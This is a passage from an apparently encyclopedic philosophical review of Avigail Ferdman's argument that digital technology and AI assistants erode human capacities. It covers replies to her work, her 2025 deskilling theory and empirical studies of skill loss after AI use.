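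Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For less experienced doctors, the figure rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, but some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported better results in later colonoscopies by doctors who had trained with AI, but studied only six doctors.

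The Polish and Norwegian results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. But a hospital that adopts AI will probably keep it, so even a temporary loss could last for years. In any case, detecting growths is a task skill, not a core capacity.

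Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied something closer to one of Ferdman's core capacities, the capacity to exercise the will. They gave people fraction problems to solve online. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could supply the answers, which the researchers removed without warning before the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and because wrong answers carried no penalty, the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

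In the larger of two fraction experiments, the researchers analysed results from 585 people. Those who had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others. They also skipped 10%, compared with 7%, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The gaps were wider in a reading experiment with 168 people, where the AI group solved 76% of the final questions and skipped 8%, while the others solved 89% and skipped 1%. The gap was also wide in the smaller fraction experiment, but the rules for excluding participants may have exaggerated it.

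Giving up on a hard problem is roughly what Ferdman means by failing to exercise the will, so these results somewhat support her suspicion that easy technology weakens the will. However, each session lasted about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards. A person who has just lost a helpful tool may skip a problem out of annoyance and be as determined as ever the next day.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the larger fraction experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A randomised experiment in a Turkish high school avoids this problem. It involved nearly 1,000 students, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high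 school math learning*. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports that students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot later got grades 17% lower without it than students who had never had it. A version with safeguards for learning largely prevented the harm. This too is a task skill, which the students had failed to develop rather than lost.

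Guidance had the opposite effect in two experiments on creativity. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) asked 460 people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as using trousers as a flag. For three rounds, some participants saw a list of ideas from an AI model, some saw a list of strategies for coming up with ideas, and the rest had no help. Everyone then worked alone on a new object. People who had seen ideas were about as original as those who had worked without help, but people who had seen strategies were less original. In the other experiment, 640 people looked for a word that connects three others, such as "book" for shelf, log and worm. Those who had received guidance were later about 11 percentage points less accurate than those who had worked alone throughout, while those who had received answers were not significantly worse.

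These results are a reason not to assume that the student who asks for objections will learn more than the one who asks for a draft. But they don't closely match her case, because participants had to read a fixed block of advice under time pressure, whereas she gets a response to an argument she has already written. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the extra reading or tiredness may have affected the results. Of the tasks in these studies, finding new uses for objects comes closest to Ferdman's capacity to create, since it calls for originality. But Ferdman also requires creative work to be valuable, and two minutes spent listing uses for a tyre can show little about whether someone can produce valuable work.

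## Responses and revision, 2024 to 2026

Ryan Wittingslow, of the University of Groningen, published a response, *Building Perfectionist Ethics into Action-theoretic Accounts of Function* (2024), in the same journal less than two months after Ferdman's article appeared. He accepts her perfectionism for the sake of argument and is enthusiastic about her four-part framework. He wants to use it in the philosophy of design and sees no good reason for her to limit it to digital technology.

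### Good of its kind and simply good

Wittingslow favours theories in the philosophy of design on which an object's function depends on people's intentions and beliefs. Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes hold that someone who ascribes a function to an object must believe that it can do a certain thing when people use it according to a plan, and that this capacity is partly why the plan works. The person must be able to justify these beliefs, and the designers must have chosen the object for this purpose and told users about the plan. On this theory, a corkscrew is for opening bottles because its makers chose its shape for that purpose and its users have grounds to expect it to work.

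Such theories can explain why a corkscrew is a good corkscrew. Philosophers call this attributive goodness, because the object is good as a member of its kind. The theories are much less helpful about predicative goodness, which is whether something is good at all. In Wittingslow's example, a Tomahawk cruise missile may be a good bomb because it does what its designers intended, but that doesn't settle whether using it is morally good. With Ferdman's framework, a designer could also ask whether an object's function and affordances help people develop and exercise their capacities.

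The missile is a poor test of the framework, though, because Ferdman's theory is about what makes a life go well, not when one person may harm another. The missile ends every capacity of the people it kills, which counts heavily against it, but whether a commander may fire it also depends on who is at the target, what they are about to do and whether anything less destructive would stop them. The framework is more useful for ordinary products. Even if an electric bicycle is excellent as a bicycle, an engineer could still ask whether its riders would otherwise have pedalled, driven or stayed at home.

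### Whether digital technology is special

Wittingslow finds Ferdman's decision to consider only digital technology "poorly motivated", since electric bicycles and corkscrews offer affordances too. He adds that she never examines what makes digital technology special. He overlooks her 2023 remark that the makers of connected devices can keep control of them after the sale, although she did not use it to justify her decision.

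In her March 2024 reply, Ferdman agreed that she had no analytic reason to separate digital technology from other technology. She said there were still moral reasons to focus on it, and offered what she called a sketch of an argument.

One reason is that digital products can spread fast enough to change a whole society's habits, which makes the ethical problems urgent. But television also entered most homes in many countries within a few decades, and cars changed the layout of cities as well as people's habits. Software usually spreads faster than either, but rebuilding a city around pedestrians takes much longer than replacing an app.

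Ferdman also argues that digital systems replace human activity. She borrows the term "algocracy" from the philosopher John Danaher for the growing role of algorithms, data and robots in governing what people do. Her example is the navigation app. But older machines replaced human activity too. Cars replaced many journeys people used to make on foot, and record players replaced some of the music families used to play at home.

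Her point about scoring is more distinctive. Social media and fitness apps give people numbers for things they once valued in subtler ways, and Ferdman fears that a society that cares about the numbers will stop valuing the capacities. Schools have graded pupils for generations, but a platform can score nearly everything a user posts, immediately and in public, including the kind of casual remarks to friends that teachers don't grade. Her remaining argument, that easy and addictive products weaken the will, applies to television at least as well as to a navigation app.

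These differences are all matters of degree. Ferdman suspects that digital technologies narrow the field of affordances more than other technologies do, but she does not make the comparison, and for the physical capacities, cars might well narrow it more than phones. Her reply is a reason to examine digital technology soon, but not to exempt other technologies. She could have drawn a sharper contrast by pointing to the control that makers keep over a product after selling it. A company can try two versions of an app on its users and keep whichever holds their attention longer, which a television manufacturer in 1970 could not do. But this would single out connected products, including connected cars, rather than digital technology as such.

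### Ordinary skills and core capacities

In her reply, Ferdman compared capacities to skills in a few sentences. *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (Ferdman 2025), published online in *AI & Society* in November 2025, develops the comparison into a theory and applies it to AI. Ferdman leaves the physical capacities aside and treats the will as a kind of "meta-capacity", because people need it to develop all the others.

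The article distinguishes two meanings of "deskilling". People may lose expertise in a particular domain, such as basket-weaving, coding or navigating, which is often harmless because it frees time to learn something else. They may also lose some of their capacity to know, create, form relationships or exercise the will, and Ferdman holds that this is always a cause for worry. *Rage against the authority machines*, an article on AI systems that give moral advice, similarly distinguishes reading maps, which is useful only as a means, from moral skills, which are valuable in themselves.

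The distinction makes the theory more believable, since Ferdman no longer has to regret the loss of every craft that machines have made obsolete. But it also weakens some of her earlier examples. She now lists navigating, writing and composing music among the kinds of expertise that people may lose without harm, although navigation apps were her main example in 2024. If a student stops writing essays, Ferdman has to show that the student's capacity to create or to know declines too. She also cites the Polish colonoscopy study as evidence of deskilling, but finding growths in the bowel is expertise in one domain. People can exercise a capacity only through particular skills, so losing enough skills must eventually damage the capacity. Ferdman does not explain how many skills people can lose before this happens, or which ones matter most.

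Ferdman argues that to acquire a capacity, people need what she calls agential control, which means starting an activity themselves and adjusting it as they go. A cook with this control notices that a sauce is too thin and changes what she is doing, while someone who acts from habit merely responds to a trigger. People gain control through habituation, a long process of practice, mistakes and disappointment. They usually need a mentor to teach them how to do something and why it is worth doing. Families, colleagues and fellow citizens can also teach them this. Ferdman thinks people learn the social and moral capacities more easily when they are physically together, partly because meeting another person's gaze helps them recognise that person as a moral agent.

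If Ferdman is right, a capacity can decline across generations. People who have learned it only superficially don't come to value mastery and so have little reason to pursue it. Once there are enough such people, children lack good teachers and grow up among adults who don't think the capacity is worth the effort. This argument goes further than the 2023 argument from disuse because it explains why the decline might continue even after the technology improved. Ferdman has no study that follows a capacity through such a decline, and one would take decades.

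### Judging surroundings instead of individuals

In the conclusion to her 2023 article, Ferdman argued that self-control was not enough and that institutions had to share responsibility. This became her main argument in 2025. She thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to be "virtuous superheroes" (Carl Mitcham's phrase) who use willpower to keep up capacities that nothing around them encourages.

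In *Technology and the Situationist Challenge to Virtue Ethics*, Fabio Tollon (2024) gives a further reason not to rely on individual effort. People are often unaware of how their surroundings affect their ability to do well, and may not even be able to tell whether they are doing well. Tollon still maintains that people have fairly stable characters, so one can accept his point without giving up on virtue. Ferdman draws on Tollon to argue that the design of a social media platform may explain a user's behaviour better than the user's dispositions do, even if the designers meant no harm.

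She calls surroundings capacity-hostile if they restrict the development and exercise of capacities, and capacity-conducive if they encourage it. She judges them along three axes:

| Axis | Conducive surroundings | Hostile surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Field of affordances | Plenty of invitations to use capacities, including the will | Few invitations, and little encouragement to compensate elsewhere |
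| Embodied engagement | People do things together in person | People interact mainly through screens |
| Interaction with other humans | People learn capacities from one another and come to value them | People deal mainly with machines |

Ferdman does not explain how to combine the axes when they conflict. A weekly video call between a boy and his grandmother involves much human interaction but little embodied engagement, and the alternative may be no contact. She is also inconsistent about how much physical presence matters. She allows in one place that people might come to value a skill together without it, though with much more difficulty, but elsewhere calls embodied practice with others necessary. The first claim, which is weaker, is easier to defend, especially since she accepted in 2023 that some anxious or neurodivergent people socialise better online.

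Ferdman borrows an argument about automation from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". If a machine does the routine work and leaves a person only the exceptions, that person gets too little practice to handle them. A washing machine frees people from drudgery without doing such damage. Ferdman worries more about people automating their writing, searching, planning, navigation and decisions all at once.

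### Forming a plan and following one

Ferdman's main case is the AI personal assistant, which she calls one of the fastest-growing uses of large language models such as ChatGPT. Personal agents of this kind reached mass use in 2026. She focuses on people who use assistants to plan their lives.

Suppose an accountant is deciding whether to retrain as a nurse. If she forms the plan herself, she has to do two things that Ferdman takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on planning. She has to settle the question by working out what she cares about and choosing. She also has to coordinate the choice with the rest of her life by fitting the course around her savings and childcare, agreeing the changes with her husband, and revising the plan if she fails an exam. This takes practical judgement, social capacities, some creativity when things go wrong, and the will to start. On one view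 Ferdman discusses, she is also deciding what kind of person to be, so she would lose something by handing over the planning even if the result were the same.

The accountant could instead ask an assistant which career would suit her, accept its suggestion and let it schedule her applications and study. Ferdman calls this plan-following and considers it worth less than forming a plan, even when the assistant's plan is good and fits the user's values. If the plan fails, the accountant may blame the assistant and learn nothing about her own judgement. She may also never have the long conversation with a friend who is a nurse, which would have informed her and deepened their friendship. Unlike a good mentor, who would gradually step back, the assistant remains available for each new decision.

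Ferdman draws the contrast too sharply. The accountant asked for help first, and she still had to decide whether to accept the suggestion. People have long followed plans proposed by parents, teachers and career advisers, and many of them developed good judgement anyway. Ferdman's account better fits her other example, Sunsama, a scheduling app that prompts users each morning to set priorities, places tasks in their calendars, reminds them to take breaks and prompts them to write a journal entry at the end of the day. Someone who works like this for years might well lose the habit of deciding what to do next.

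Ferdman accepts that much offloading is harmless. Using an assistant to arrange a day's appointments or talk through a life goal does not make a person's surroundings hostile. Handing over some planning is also harmless if it enables the person to exercise their capacities in other activities. The accountant might let an assistant organise her week so that she can spend Saturdays volunteering on a ward. Ferdman is concerned about an assistant that acts as companion, moral adviser, life coach and butler all at once, and so takes over most of the planning and much of the execution.

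Ferdman's revised position partly answers the objection that people can exercise a capacity elsewhere. In 2023 she replied mainly that repeated activities become practices. She now accepts that offloading is harmless when people do exercise the capacity elsewhere, and asks whether their surroundings discourage them from doing so. She thinks they will, because automation is spreading across so many activities that fewer alternatives remain, and because a very convenient assistant gives its users little practice in making an effort. But both reasons are predictions about what people do with the time and energy they save, and she cites no evidence on that. The objection still stands for anyone who uses the time well.

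### Remedies and the charge of paternalism

Ferdman wants designers to build assistants that people outgrow. She compares recommender systems to vending machines, which efficiently supply more of what users already like, and proposes making them more like toolboxes. An assistant could include surprising or even uncomfortable suggestions, so that users have to investigate them and get used to difficulty. She also proposes time limits, practical tips for use away from the screen, and features that openly guide users to disengage and spend time with other people. She wants companies to present assistants as a way to practise planning and to stop marketing them as able to do everything.

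Users can already ask a chatbot for surprising ideas or for help in becoming less dependent on it. Ferdman replies that few ordinary users will do so, and that a model trained to satisfy its users may not reliably provide real surprises. Both points support changing the design. But surprising suggestions would do little about plan-following, because the accountant who accepts an unexpected career from an assistant is still following the assistant's plan. Guiding users to disengage addresses the problem more directly. However, users would then spend less time with companies' products, and Ferdman does not explain what would persuade companies to accept that.

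Ferdman's standard for surroundings has also become more demanding. They must encourage people to exercise their capacities, because people may not take an opportunity just because they have it. She mentions libraries, community centres and good public spaces, which hardly anyone would call paternalistic, since nobody has to go to them. A time limit that an adult cannot switch off is different, because it overrides the adult's choice for their own good. In the abstract of a talk on the same theme, *AI, human-capacity habituation, and the deskilling problem*, she also calls for a political morality that "regulates against" capacity-hostile AI environments, which could mean removing products that people want.

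Ferdman has a reasonable defence. Companies already steer users towards coming back, so leaving the design alone would not free people's choices from influence. And if people learn capacities from one another, those who stop exercising theirs may leave others with fewer people to learn from. She therefore describes protecting capacities as an obligation people have to one another. This argument justifies some public action, but it is weaker when a private use of an assistant affects almost nobody else. Compulsory limits also fit badly with her own theory, because a user locked out of an app after an hour stops without exercising the will. A limit that users choose, and can override with some effort, would give them more practice in self-control. It would also suit people who depend on an assistant because they find planning unusually hard.

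### Later uses and a rival criterion

Wittingslow's commentary, *Building Perfectionist Ethics into Action-theoretic Accounts of Function*, appears to be the only sustained published reply to the 2023 article. The Australian National University's record lists two citations of the commentary. Ferdman has done most of the work to develop the framework, with a grant from the Notre Dame Tech Ethics Lab for research on AI and human capacities, according to the Neaman Institute.

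*Empathetic Large Language Models* (2025), published in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, makes a closely related argument that AI companions are likely to impoverish users' social capacities and may draw them away from people who could offer real friendship. It recommends designing such models as tools for practising social interaction, much as Ferdman recommends for assistants. However, the Technion, Ferdman's institution, lists the article among its own research, so it may not show that her ideas have spread further.

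*Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), a paper on AI agents in social science, cites Ferdman's 2025 article, not the original. It says she documented that workers are ceding problem-solving expertise to AI, and uses this to argue that doctoral students need deeper training in theory. Ferdman's article presents no data of its own, but gives reasons to expect such a loss and cites other people's research on it. The recommendation may still be sensible.

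Other writers have proposed tests that resemble hers, though they may not have drawn on her work. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) proposes judging a practice by whether the people engaged in it can genuinely use an important capacity, and recommends handing the work to AI when they cannot. This proposal is meant to answer the objection that protecting capacities amounts to defending old routines. The paper also points out that AI may shift capacity from one group to another. For example, staff who design an automated service may gain understanding and control while the people who receive its decisions lose both. Ferdman's axes could miss this shift because they measure how favourable surroundings are, but not who benefits from them.

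A 2026 conference abstract, *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, offers a rival criterion, though not as a reply to Ferdman. It argues that the only skills and capacities people should avoid losing are those that make up individual or collective autonomy. These include the general ability to make informed decisions over a lifetime, the abilities that democracy requires, and abilities that it says AI cannot simulate, such as moral cognition. It supports this view with arguments about unhealthy dependence, an electromagnetic pulse, the value of autonomy and the right to an open future.

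Both criteria would protect the accountant's ability to decide on a career. They differ over someone who makes sound decisions and votes thoughtfully but has let their creativity decline. Ferdman would say this person is faring badly, while the autonomy-based approach gives no obvious reason for concern. The autonomy-based approach is therefore easier for people who reject perfectionism to accept, and it gives a regulator fewer grounds for interfering with how adults spend their time. Its weak point is the category of abilities that AI cannot simulate, which could shrink as AI improves. If an AI system came to simulate moral judgement well, people would still have reason to keep their own, but the approach would have to justify this by autonomy alone. Ferdman would not have to change her view, because she holds that people flourish by exercising moral judgement, however well a machine can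 do it.
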